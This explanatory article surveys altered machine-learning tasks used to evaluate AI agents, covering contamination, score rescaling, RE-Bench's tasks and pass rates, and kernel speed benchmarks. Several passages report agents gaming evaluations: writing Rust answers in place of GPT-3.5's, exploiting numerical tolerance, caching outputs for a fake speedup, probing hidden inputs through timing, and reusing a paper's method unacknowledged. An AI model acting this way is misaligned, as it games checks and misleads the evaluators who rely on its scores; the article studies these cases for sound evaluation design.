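# Machine-learning tasks made new by changed objectives and unusual constraints

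## What an altered machine-learning task is and why evaluators build them

An altered machine-learning task is a familiar problem with a changed rule, budget or score, so that no public solution fits it exactly. Evaluators give these tasks to AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps with little or no human help. The evaluators want to know whether an agent can do machine-learning research when it cannot just copy a public solution.

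The interest comes largely from forecasting. Many experts expect that fully automated AI research would speed up AI progress enormously, so they want to know how close it is. The research organisation Epoch AI observes in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that forecasters have mostly extrapolated quantities that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks a model can finish. It also observes that benchmarks leave out much of a researcher's job, such as running five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. Altered tasks address the narrower problem of keeping a benchmark score from measuring what a model remembers. They still leave out that part of the job, because each task has a clear score.

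### What the agent receives

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a set of research problems drawn from conference papers, defines a task as starter code, a written description and a grader, with optional limits on time and spending. One task concerns how to split materials-science text into units that a model can process. The starter code loads the data and contains older methods. The description sets the goal of better accuracy on twelve sub-tasks, such as picking out named entities. The grader computes the scores, and the agent has 12 hours and up to $10 for model fees.

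The data usually comes in three parts. The agent trains models on the training set, compares them on the validation set, and receives its final score on a test set that it never sees. The test set is hidden because an agent that tries a hundred variants and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows the model under test only its validation scores and counts the test score as the result. It also limits the agent to 40 hours on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre processor) and 120 hours of elapsed time. The H100 hours count only while the processor is busy, so an agent can think for an hour without using any of them.

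A task also needs rules about what the agent may change. Without them, an agent can raise its score by editing the scoring script or by training a much larger model than the baseline, the starting solution against which evaluators measure improvement. Evaluators call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the task's designers did not intend or permit. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent edit only a marked region of the code, keeps the evaluation fixed, and rejects any submission whose model exceeds a size limit.

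### How a language model learns

Many altered tasks start from the training of a small language model. Such a model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is its average surprise at the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

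A lower loss is better. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these tasks use as a starting point, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that gave every one of those tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Because the loss depends on how a model splits text into tokens, some tasks use bits per byte instead, which is the total loss, converted to bits, divided by the number of bytes in the text. If a token covers four bytes on average, a loss of 3.28 is about 1.18 bits per byte.

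Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers that use an operation called attention to move information between positions. For each token, attention scores the relevance of every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The conversion is usually softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

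The numbers that the network learns are its parameters, or weights; the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million. At each training step, the network processes a batch of text, the software calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and the optimizer determines how far to move it. The simplest optimizer moves each weight by the slope of the loss times a fixed learning rate, while popular ones such as Adam also keep running averages of past slopes. People choose the learning rate, batch size and number of layers, which are called hyperparameters.

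Almost all of this arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a GPU. Compute budgets are usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour.

### Why a public solution spoils the measurement

Contamination is the presence of a task or its solution in the data a model was trained on. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is especially exposed to it because the benchmark consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model and winners often post their code and explain their approach. A model trained on those posts may reproduce the winning strategy without being able to find one for a new problem. In early experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4, before any fine-tuning, could continue the data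 table from one well-known Kaggle competition when given its first few rows.

Chan and colleagues looked for the effect in two ways. First, they measured the familiarity of GPT-4o's base model with each competition. Their measure was the average probability the model gave to the words of the competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, and it did not correlate with the agent's score. Second, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the problems came from. The agent won medals in 8.4% of the disguised competitions and 8.5% of the originals.

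These results are reassuring mainly about GPT-4o. An agent that wins a medal in fewer than one competition in ten is making little use of the winners' posts, whether or not it has read them. A stronger model might make better use of the same memory. The disguise also hid only the name of the problem, so a model could still recognise its type and recall what works. Chan and colleagues had software to catch copied code, but they concede that reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect and give no guarantee for later models.

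Elsewhere the inflation is visible. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites GSM1k, a faithful re-creation of a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, on which models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%. It also describes contamination during the test, when an agent with web access looks up the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents searched for a training method as good as one in a recent paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest. It had probably seen the paper in training, and it rebuilt part of the published method without mentioning it. Owen and Bye attribute the score mostly to memorization.

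Not everyone regards such knowledge as a defect. *AIRA_2* (2026), which presents a research agent tested on MLE-bench, concedes that reasoning and recall are hard to separate on that benchmark and recommends more private benchmarks. It also gives the opposite argument, that all public material could be allowed and agents could try to improve on the winning solutions, as human researchers do. An evaluator who accepts this argument has to credit only what goes beyond the known solutions, and so must know what those solutions are. Lyu and colleagues take a similar approach. In each task, they include as a baseline the strongest established method they could reproduce, so that an agent is unlikely to beat it by recalling a known method. They also switch off web search.

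Another remedy is to use problems too recent for the model to have seen, but this is laborious and does not work for long. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers from 2025 conferences and ended with five tasks. After Owen and Bye's task was built, developers released models with newer training data before the final write-up. Tasks written from scratch and kept secret last longer, but outsiders cannot inspect them, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of theirs took 30 hours to design and implement.

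Altering an existing task should take less work than building a new one, since the data, the code and much of the scoring script already exist. Test designers in other fields also alter existing material. CL-Bench, a test of learning from supplied documents, includes texts with altered scientific definitions and historical events. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of CL-Bench tasks without the documents. The comparison with machine-learning tasks is limited, because changing a historical date makes the remembered date wrong, while a remembered technique may work exactly as well after an evaluator changes a rule in a training task.

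### Four kinds of alteration

Evaluators have four main ways to change a familiar problem:

- They forbid components. RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, includes a language model built without division or exponentiation.
- They cap compute, time or size. Parameter Golf was a contest for the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes.
- They change the loss or the score. An image classifier, for instance, might receive the accuracy on its worst category as its score, where the familiar version uses the average.
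- They keep the output fixed and reward speed. In KernelBench, the agent rewrites standard operations from the PyTorch library so that they return the same results in less time.

Real tasks often combine a changed objective with an unusual constraint. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents trained a small language model to a target loss but could change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial weights and some hyperparameters. The score was the number of training steps, whereas the main contest measures elapsed time. The two changes interact. When only steps count, a faster kernel, which would help greatly in the main contest, does not improve the score, and an optimizer that takes twice as long per step is not penalized.

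The kinds also differ in how they affect the use of existing knowledge. A ban rules out particular techniques but leaves the rest of the literature usable. A cap doesn't prohibit any technique by name, but it changes which ones work best, since a method that helps only after a day of training is useless in ten minutes. A changed score can have either effect, depending on how closely it follows the old one. A speed task leaves every published speed-up available, but it appeals to evaluators because they can check the output automatically against the original.

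### Three meanings of "novel"

Calling an altered task novel can mean three things. The weakest claim is that no public solution to this exact task exists. A stronger claim is that no published recipe (any method available in papers, libraries or public code before the attempt began) scores well on it. The strongest is that any solution needs a new idea to score well. A task that meets the strongest claim also meets the other two, but the reverse is not always true.

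Recognising handwritten digits is a standard beginner's exercise, with tens of thousands of labelled images, each 28 pixels square. Suppose an evaluator turns every image upside down and limits the network to 10,000 parameters. If a thorough search finds no posted solution under these rules, the task is novel in the weakest sense.

A textbook convolutional network, a design from the last century, slides small filters across an image. A small version could have a layer of 8 filters, a layer of 16 filters and a final layer that chooses among the ten digits. With filters five pixels square and the usual shrinking of the image after each filter layer, the three layers have 208, 3,216 and 2,570 parameters, or 5,994 in total, well under the cap. The network starts from random weights and has no built-in assumption about which way is up, so it learns upside-down digits as easily as upright ones.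 A published recipe therefore scores well without modification or any new idea.

If the evaluator lowered the cap to 300 parameters, the textbook network would no longer fit. A solver might then have to combine several published tricks for shrinking networks and adjust them to work together. The task could then pass the second test but still fail the third.

Evaluators can check some of these claims more thoroughly than others. A search gives decent evidence on the first. To test the second, evaluators have to run the obvious published recipes on the altered task and measure how well each one transfers, meaning how much it still improves the score. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal around the first two claims, writing its tasks so that known solutions do not carry over. Nobody can establish the third in advance, because that would mean ruling out every combination of existing methods. Evaluators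 can, however, examine good solutions afterwards and ask whether the main idea was imported unchanged, adapted, or original.

### Putting scores on a common scale

To decide whether a recipe "scores well", an evaluator needs a scale. A loss of 3.4 means little to an outsider, and no one can average it with an accuracy or a running time. Most benchmarks therefore rescale the raw score *y* between two anchors, a baseline and a reference solution:

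$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{baseline}}}{y_{\text{reference}} - y_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline scores 0 and the reference scores 1. If the baseline has a loss of 4.0 and the reference has a loss of 3.2, an agent that reaches 3.4 closes 0.6 of the 0.8 gap and scores 0.75. The formula works whether higher or lower raw scores are better, because the signs cancel. In *MLRC-Bench*, a suite of seven competition tasks, the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human participant.

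*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) argues against the simpler rule of recording only whether the agent beat the baseline, because it scores a strong submission the same as a marginal one and a near miss the same as a complete failure. The rule would also give little guidance to anyone using the benchmark to train agents, since most attempts on most of its tasks do not beat the baseline.

Benchmarks use different anchors, which changes the score. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) sets 0 at the result of a random guess or default recipe and 1 at the best result known to be attainable. Jaffe and Sherburn set 0 at a deliberately weak submission and 1 at the best human expert's attempt, and they allow scores above 1. Lyu and colleagues assign 0 to the worst baseline and 0.5 to the best, on a curve that leaves the upper half of the scale for results that beat every baseline. If the worst baseline had a loss of 4.0,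 the best had a loss of 3.2, and the upper limit were a loss of zero, the agent's loss of 3.4 would score about 0.44.

Some scales are curved for another reason, to give more weight to gains near a perfect score. AIRS-Bench, a suite of 20 tasks from recent papers, takes the logarithm of the distance from a perfect score, according to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026). A rise in accuracy from 90% to 99% then counts as much as one from 99% to 99.9%. ResearchGym has no lower anchor and divides the agent's score by that of the published method. This is easy to compute but makes weak results look strong. If the baseline is 80% accurate and the published method 84%, an agent that returns the baseline unchanged gets 0.95.

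Rescaled totals are therefore comparable only when the anchors are the same, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes this caution about its own aggregate scores. The lower anchor matters especially for altered tasks. In the language-model example, if a published recipe applied unchanged reaches a loss of 3.3, it receives 0.88 of the available credit when measured from the baseline of 4.0, despite containing no new idea. If the evaluator makes that recipe the baseline, the same submission receives no credit.

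## RE-Bench: a language model built without division or exponentiation

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks for comparing AI agents with human experts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, released it in 2024. Each task comes with starter code, an automatic scorer and an official solution, so evaluators can rescale a score relative to those of the starter code and the official solution. METR estimates that each task takes a skilled person eight hours.

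METR's public repository, *RE-Bench* (2024), lists the scores of the starting code and the official solution for each task. Higher scores are better in the scaling-law, Rust and chatbot tasks, and lower scores are better in the other four.

| Task | Familiar problem | What METR altered | Starting score | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted architecture | Train a model to predict text | Forbids division, exponentiation and other common operations | 1.81 | 1.13 |
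| Scaling law | Choose the model size and training length for a large run | Caps each experiment at a fiftieth of the large run's compute | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Fix embedding | Bring a language model to a low loss | Supplies a damaged model with shuffled token vectors | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Rust programming | Solve programming-contest problems | Requires the agent to get the answers out of GPT-3.5, an old model, in the language Rust | 0.00 | 0.13 |
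| Chatbot | Fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning (training on a reward) | Uses GPT-2 as the model and another language model as the judge | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning script | Fine-tune a language model | Keeps the behaviour fixed and rewards speed | 5.6 (272 seconds) | 4.54 (94 seconds) |
| Prefix-sum kernel | Compute running totals on a GPU | Keeps the output fixed and rewards speed | 1.56 (4.76 ms) | 0.47 (1.6 ms) |

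In the embedding, Rust and chatbot tasks, METR handicapped the material, a kind of change that bans, caps and new scores don't quite cover. In the embedding task, for example, it shuffled the table that maps tokens to vectors, so each token gets another token's vector. This raises the loss to 10.5, barely better than the 10.8 of uniform guessing. Nobody would normally need to repair this damage, so a ready-made public solution is unlikely.

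METR also tried to keep the tasks out of training data. It stores some solution files in password-protected archives and asks people not to publish unprotected solutions or use the tasks to train frontier models. The requests are informal, and the task descriptions have been public since 2024.

### What the ban removes

In the restricted-architecture task, the agent has to build a text-prediction model from a limited set of operations in PyTorch, the usual library for neural networks, without division or exponentiation. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on five of the seven tasks, adds that the ready-made softmax, convolution and normalization layers are also off limits. It describes the model as a masked language model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, unlike GPT-2, which uses only the text that comes before.

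Many of the divisions in a neural network are easy to replace under this rule. Dividing by 64 is the same as multiplying by 0.015625, and a programmer can type that number into the code. The same method works for the scaling step in standard attention, which divides every score by a constant that depends only on the dimension of the vectors. Division is harder to replace when the divisor depends on the data, because the programmer can't work out its reciprocal in advance.

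Softmax and layer normalization, two standard parts of a transformer, both have such a divisor. Some smaller parts also break the rule but are easy to replace. Many transformers use the activation function GELU, whose formula contains an exponential. A solver can swap it for ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The original transformer marked each token's position with sines and cosines, but GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and only has to add it. The popular optimizer Adam divides by a running average at every step, but it is part of the training procedure, and METR's description restricts only the model.

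### Softmax and attention with ReLU

If the attention scores for a token are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, softmax gives position *j* the weight

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

This uses both forbidden operations. The numerator is an exponential, and it is divided by a sum that changes with every input. For three positions with scores of 3, 1 and −1, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, their sum is 23.17, and the rounded weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

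The simplest published substitute puts ReLU in place of the exponential and divides by the number of positions. Researchers had tried this in image transformers by 2023 and found that it could come close to softmax. The number of positions is a constant if every input has the same length, so a solver can again multiply by a number typed in beforehand:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{n}\max(0, s_j)$$

The same three scores now give weights of 1, 0.33 and 0. The order of importance is unchanged, and the irrelevant position gets no weight. But the weights add up to 1.33, and they double if all the scores double, whereas softmax weights always add up to one. The size of attention's output therefore depends on the size of the scores, and another part of the network has to keep it under control.

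Another way around the ban is to rebuild softmax from multiplication and addition, provided that the permitted set includes them. Newton's method finds the reciprocal of a number *a* by repeating one step:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x\,(2 - a x)$$

With *a* = 23.17 and a first guess of 0.04, one step gives 0.04293 and the next gives 0.04316, which matches the true reciprocal to four digits. The first guess must lie between zero and 2/*a*, so the solver has to know roughly how large the sum can get. The solver can also approximate an exponential, because *eˣ* is close to (1 + *x*/256) raised to the 256th power, which takes eight successive squarings to compute. For *x* = 3 the result is 19.74, against a true value of 20.09. A strict grader might say these approximations evade the rule, but they would let a solver keep almost the whole standard transformer, using numerical methods much older than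 deep learning.

### Layer normalization and networks without it

Layer normalization rescales the vector for each token so that its entries have an average of zero and a standard spread:

$$\text{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b_i$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and *g* and *b* are learned. Computing the mean is not a problem, since it only requires dividing by the fixed number of entries. Dividing by the square root is a problem because its value depends on the data, and a square root is itself a power of one half. The vector (1, 2, 3, 6) has a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.5, so before *g* and *b* are applied it becomes (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). The result would be the same if every entry were ten times larger, and this insensitivity to scale makes the layer useful.

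A deep network needs some control of this kind because each layer adds its output to its input, which can make the numbers grow large enough to destabilize training. If the input and output are unrelated and have equal variance, the variance doubles at each addition, and after 12 additions it is 4,096 times the original.

Normalization-free networks can control the growth by multiplying each layer's output by a small number before adding it. With a factor of 0.1, the variance grows by 1% per addition and by about 13% after 12 additions. In a version published for transformers in 2020, the factor starts at zero, so the input initially passes through unchanged, and the network learns the factor during training. Other researchers shrink the initial weights. All of these methods need only multiplication and addition inside the model.

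A published replacement for normalization may still break the rules, though. DeepMind trained competitive image classifiers without normalization layers in 2021, but those networks divide each layer's weights by their standard deviation. "Transformers without Normalization" (2025) replaces normalization layers with a tanh function, whose formula contains both exponentials and a division.

Removing softmax and normalization together is also harder than removing either alone. When researchers replaced softmax with ReLU in attention, they kept normalization layers, which absorb changes of scale. Most attention networks without normalization keep softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one. A solver who removes both loses two controls on the size of the numbers and has to find scaling factors that work for the combination. This may take many trial runs, but the solver can adapt published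 methods.

A solver can also give up attention. MLP-Mixer, an image network from 2021, moves information between positions with ordinary learned layers, although its original form includes normalization and GELU. The solver then has to find which of several known designs gives the lowest loss in the time available. One of the agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, built versions with ReLU attention and with a mixer and trained them one after another. None beat a simpler design it already had. The agent split eight hours among at least six architectures, so this single run is weak evidence against ReLU attention in general. It does suggest that ReLU attention, the most obvious substitute for softmax, is not the best choice for this task.

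### What the score rewards

METR scores the task by the natural logarithm of the loss minus 1.5:

$$\text{score} = \ln(\text{loss} - 1.5)$$

The starting loss of 7.64 gives a score of ln(7.64 − 1.5), or 1.81, and the official solution's loss of 4.6 gives ln(4.6 − 1.5), or 1.13. Suppose an agent gets the loss down to 6.0. Its score is ln 4.5, or 1.50, which covers 0.31 of the 0.68 between the starting score and the official solution's, or about 45%. Measured by raw loss, the agent would have covered 1.64 of 3.04, or 54%, so the logarithm makes the early part of the improvement count for less and the rest count for more.

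The subtraction strengthens this effect. The next table shows how much the score improves when the loss falls by 0.5 at four points, with and without the subtraction.

| Fall in loss | Gain with 1.5 subtracted | Gain from a plain logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 7.0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4.6 to 4.1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 3.5 to 3.0 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 to 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

With the subtraction, the last of these gains is worth eight times as much as the first, compared with about three times under a plain logarithm. The formula treats 1.5 as a floor, and each halving of the loss's distance from it improves the score by 0.69. A floor above zero makes sense because nobody can predict text perfectly, so an agent at a loss of 2.5 can reduce it by much less than 2.5.

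On this measure, the official solution almost exactly halves the starting solution's distance to the floor. That leaves a good deal of room for improvement, and agents have made some. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 the official solution and told them to improve on it, with eight hours and up to $50 of model fees per run. The four runs scored 1.03, 0.73, 0.69 and 1.02. The best score, 0.69, corresponds to a loss of about 3.5, which is 36% closer to the floor than the official solution's.

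The experiment gave some agents background material written like a research paper, and others a structured package that also recorded what earlier agents had tried and abandoned. Sonnet 4.5 did better with the record of failures, scoring 0.73 with it and 1.03 without (lower is better), but Sonnet 4.6 did worse, scoring 1.02 with it and 0.69 without. Each condition was run only once, so the difference could easily be luck.

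All four agents stayed within the same family of models as the official solution. The best run settled on a modified version of the design in its first half hour and spent the rest of its time training that one model. The other run that did well, scoring 0.73, trained a single model for about seven hours. Both agents improved a solution they had been given, mostly through longer and better training, so their scores don't show whether either could have found the design alone.

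### Predicting a large training run from small ones

The unusual constraint in the scaling-law task is a cap on compute. The agent must choose the size and number of training steps for a language model that will be trained with 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up training). Its experiments may use at most 10¹⁶ FLOPs each, a fiftieth of that amount. The agent must also predict the loss the model will reach.

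Choosing the size involves a trade-off, because the total compute is fixed. A common approximation for transformers is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the compute in FLOPs, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model twice as large can therefore see only half as much text. Very small models cannot make use of all the text, very large ones see too little of it, and the lowest loss lies somewhere in between.

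Developers solve this problem routinely with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of small runs. The standard procedure has four steps:

- Choose several small compute budgets, such as 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOPs.
- At each budget, train models of different sizes and note which size has the lowest loss.
- Plot the best sizes against compute on logarithmic axes, where they usually fall close to a straight line.
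- Extend the line to the target budget.

An agent could make a fair guess at the size without running experiments. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the best balance for large language models is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting *D* = 20*N* into the approximation gives 120*N*² = 5 × 10¹⁷, so *N* is about 65 million parameters and *D* about 1.3 billion tokens. The rule comes from much larger models and may be somewhat off at this size, where the table of token vectors holds a large share of the parameters. But the loss changes slowly near its minimum, so a moderate error in size would raise it only slightly.

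Predicting the loss itself is harder. Suppose the best losses at the three small budgets are 5.0, 4.4 and 3.98. A curve that levels off at 3.0 passes through all three points and predicts 3.53 at the target. A straight line on logarithmic axes through the last two points predicts 3.36. The forecasts differ by about 0.17, although both fit the two largest experiments exactly. The agent can't check them by training the full model, because of the cap.

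The score combines the loss for the chosen setting, which METR looks up from runs it has already made at the full budget, with the error of the agent's prediction. The starting score is 0.24, and the official solution scores 0.84. Grading is quick because the scorer does not train anything.

The cap is a mild alteration. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed would finish the target run in about 20 minutes, so without the cap an agent could try many settings at full size and keep the best. The cap prevents this and recreates the situation in which developers normally use scaling laws, when the large run is too expensive to repeat, so the published recipe becomes the natural method to use.

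### How models score now

Models have gone from failing almost all of these tasks to passing almost all of them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page compiled from METR's public run logs, lists the share of runs that each model passed. A selection:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| o1 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
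| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Pass rates rise most steeply at the end of the list. METR added Opus 4.5 to its published measurements in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The samples are small, though, and Opus 4.6's pass rate of 0.9744 is what 38 passes in 39 runs would give. Oddly, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25% of its runs, a lower rate than GPT-5, even though it is a later model specialised for programming. The list stops in early 2026, and Anthropic has built stronger models since.

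An agent can pass without matching the official solution. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains that METR converts the continuous scores on each RE-Bench task into passes and failures, with the threshold set at the average score of the human attempts that lasted between seven and nine hours. That average includes people who made little progress as well as those who did very well. Opus 4.6 therefore almost always did at least as well as the average skilled person after a working day, but the pass rate does not show how far it exceeded that average.

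In the restricted-architecture task, for instance, if the average person had scored 1.3, agents scoring 1.29 and 0.69 would both pass, although the second would have brought its loss much closer to the floor of 1.5. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that other benchmarks lose information in the same way. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the ten best agents tie when the bar is the median human, although their contest scores differ. Hu argues that pass/fail scoring causes much of the apparent exhaustion of benchmarks, and that a higher bar would only postpone the problem. If so, RE-Bench's seven tasks may still distinguish strong models, because they all produce continuous scores.

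A recent METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives some support to this. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a task very similar to the one in RE-Bench, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. They were about 1.8 times as fast, even though Opus 4.6 already had a near-perfect pass rate on similar work.

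### What METR has used since

METR stopped relying on the seven RE-Bench tasks alone long before models passed them all. Since 2025 it has combined them with other software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. All seven count as eight-hour tasks, so they help measure models whose horizon is near eight hours but add little once it is far longer.

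In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. Even in the larger collection, METR noted, relatively few tasks were beyond the latest models. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. RE-Bench is still part of the collection.

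Some of the newest evaluations use open-ended machine-learning problems with a continuous score, and others use work that a program can't score. METR (2026) relied mainly on a task of the first kind, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with information from Anthropic, when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of these evaluations useful.

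### Close to known work, or better at adapting it?

The rise from 0% to 97% has two possible explanations. The tasks may always have been close to published work, so models only had to recall it and apply it competently. Or the tasks may have required real adaptation, and models became capable of it.

There is a good case for the first explanation. Softmax and layer normalization both had published substitutes before METR released the benchmark, and the scaling-law task is close to a textbook exercise. Also, if the average expert can reach the pass mark in a working day, reaching it does not normally require a discovery.

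That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the literature also predates the early models. GPT-4o and o1 came out in 2024, when the main papers on ReLU attention, normalization-free networks and scaling laws had been public for at least several months and in most cases for years, yet the two models passed only 0% and 7% of their runs. They probably lacked the ability to carry a known idea through to a working result over many hours. Kwa and colleagues saw this kind of weakness when they examined failed runs across METR's wider set of tasks. In 12 of 31 unsuccessful runs, an early version of GPT-4 repeated actions that had already failed. o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in 16. Kwa and colleagues attribute the progress of later models largely to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger reasoning and better use of tools.

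Leaked solutions might also have helped. Liu and colleagues' paper describes official solutions, despite METR's request that people not publish them, so the tasks are no longer a fair test of any model trained on the paper. The paper came out in April 2026, two months after METR published its results for Opus 4.6, so it can't explain that model's score. Earlier material might have contributed, since METR has shared thousands of transcripts of agents working on these tasks. Nobody has published a contamination test for the models at the top of the list.

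The Rust task shows that an agent can score highly without recalling or adapting research. The task was meant to test how well an agent could prompt and organise GPT-3.5. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, both agents eventually wrote Rust answers themselves and stored them for the program to use in place of GPT-3.5's. One of them got 78 of 165 problems right, or 47%, against 13% for the official solution. Writing the answers was competent programming and arguably reward hacking, and it did not require a better way of prompting GPT-3.5.

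Both explanations are probably partly right. METR's changes removed the ready-made answer but left the necessary methods in the literature, and until about the end of 2025 combining those methods was hard enough that most models failed most of the time. A pass on RE-Bench is therefore decent evidence that an agent can adapt known methods to an unfamiliar rule, at least where it did not bypass the task as in the Rust case. It is poor evidence that the agent can produce a new method, because the average human expert, whose score set the pass mark, did not need one.

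## Kernel and training-script tasks: the same output in less time

In two of RE-Bench's tasks, the prefix-sum kernel and the fine-tuning script, the agent starts with a correct program and has to make it faster. The script comes from LLM Foundry, a public library for training language models. METR scores both tasks by the natural logarithm of the running time, and in both the official solution is about three times as fast as the starting code.

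A speed task needs a reference program that defines the correct output, a check that the new program's output agrees with it, and a timer. Any slow program can serve as the reference, so evaluators can produce hundreds of these tasks, but making the check strict enough is harder.

### Checking that the output is the same

An exact comparison would reject correct kernels, so evaluators have to accept small differences from the reference output. A fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order from the reference, which can change how the results are rounded. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, since the format can't represent 2049, but 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050.

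Agents can use that tolerance to change the computation. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) included a task that required agents to round the attention weights before summing them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 summed them before rounding. Their errors stayed below 40% of the permitted amount in every public test, and the change was caught only in a separate code review by another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the six competitors.

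Agents can also exploit the way programs are timed. In a trial with fixed inputs in *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), one agent's program stored its first answer and returned it on later calls, for an apparent speedup of 5,309 times. On new inputs, the same program was 20 times as fast as the baseline. The benchmark therefore draws fresh inputs from a secret source, reports only the program's speed to the agent, and uses a second secret source for the final grade. One agent still tried to discover the size of the hidden inputs by submitting a program that paused for a time calculated from that size, so that the reported speed would reveal it. This did not help the agent, because the final inputs were different.

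KernelBench, which popularised this kind of test in 2025, is now mostly of historical interest. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes the suite as having 250 problems: 100 single operations such as softmax, 100 short chains of operations, and 50 complete networks. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 wrote a correct kernel for 46 of the 100 chains on its first attempt and for all 100 within ten rounds of feedback, but on average those kernels were no faster than PyTorch's own. Budanaz and colleagues found 14 problems on which a program could ignore its input and still pass, even under the revised check in *KernelBench-Verified*.

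### Techniques that work on almost any kernel

An H100 multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. Most kernels do far fewer operations per byte, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. Programmers have four standard ways to reduce the wait.

Tiling means loading a block of data into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units and reusing it there. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Each of the 16.8 million outputs depends on 8,192 input numbers, so fetching them separately for each output would take 137 billion reads. With blocks of 128 by 128, the kernel uses each number 128 times per load, and the total falls to about 1.1 billion reads.

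Fusion puts several consecutive operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results never travel to main memory and back. If one kernel adds a constant to every entry of an array, a second applies ReLU and a third multiplies by another constant, they read and write the array three times in total. A fused kernel reads and writes it once, so it can be up to three times as fast. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel from 2022, combines tiling and fusion. It computes attention in blocks and keeps running totals for the softmax, so it never stores the full table of scores, which for 8,192 tokens has 67 million entries per attention head.

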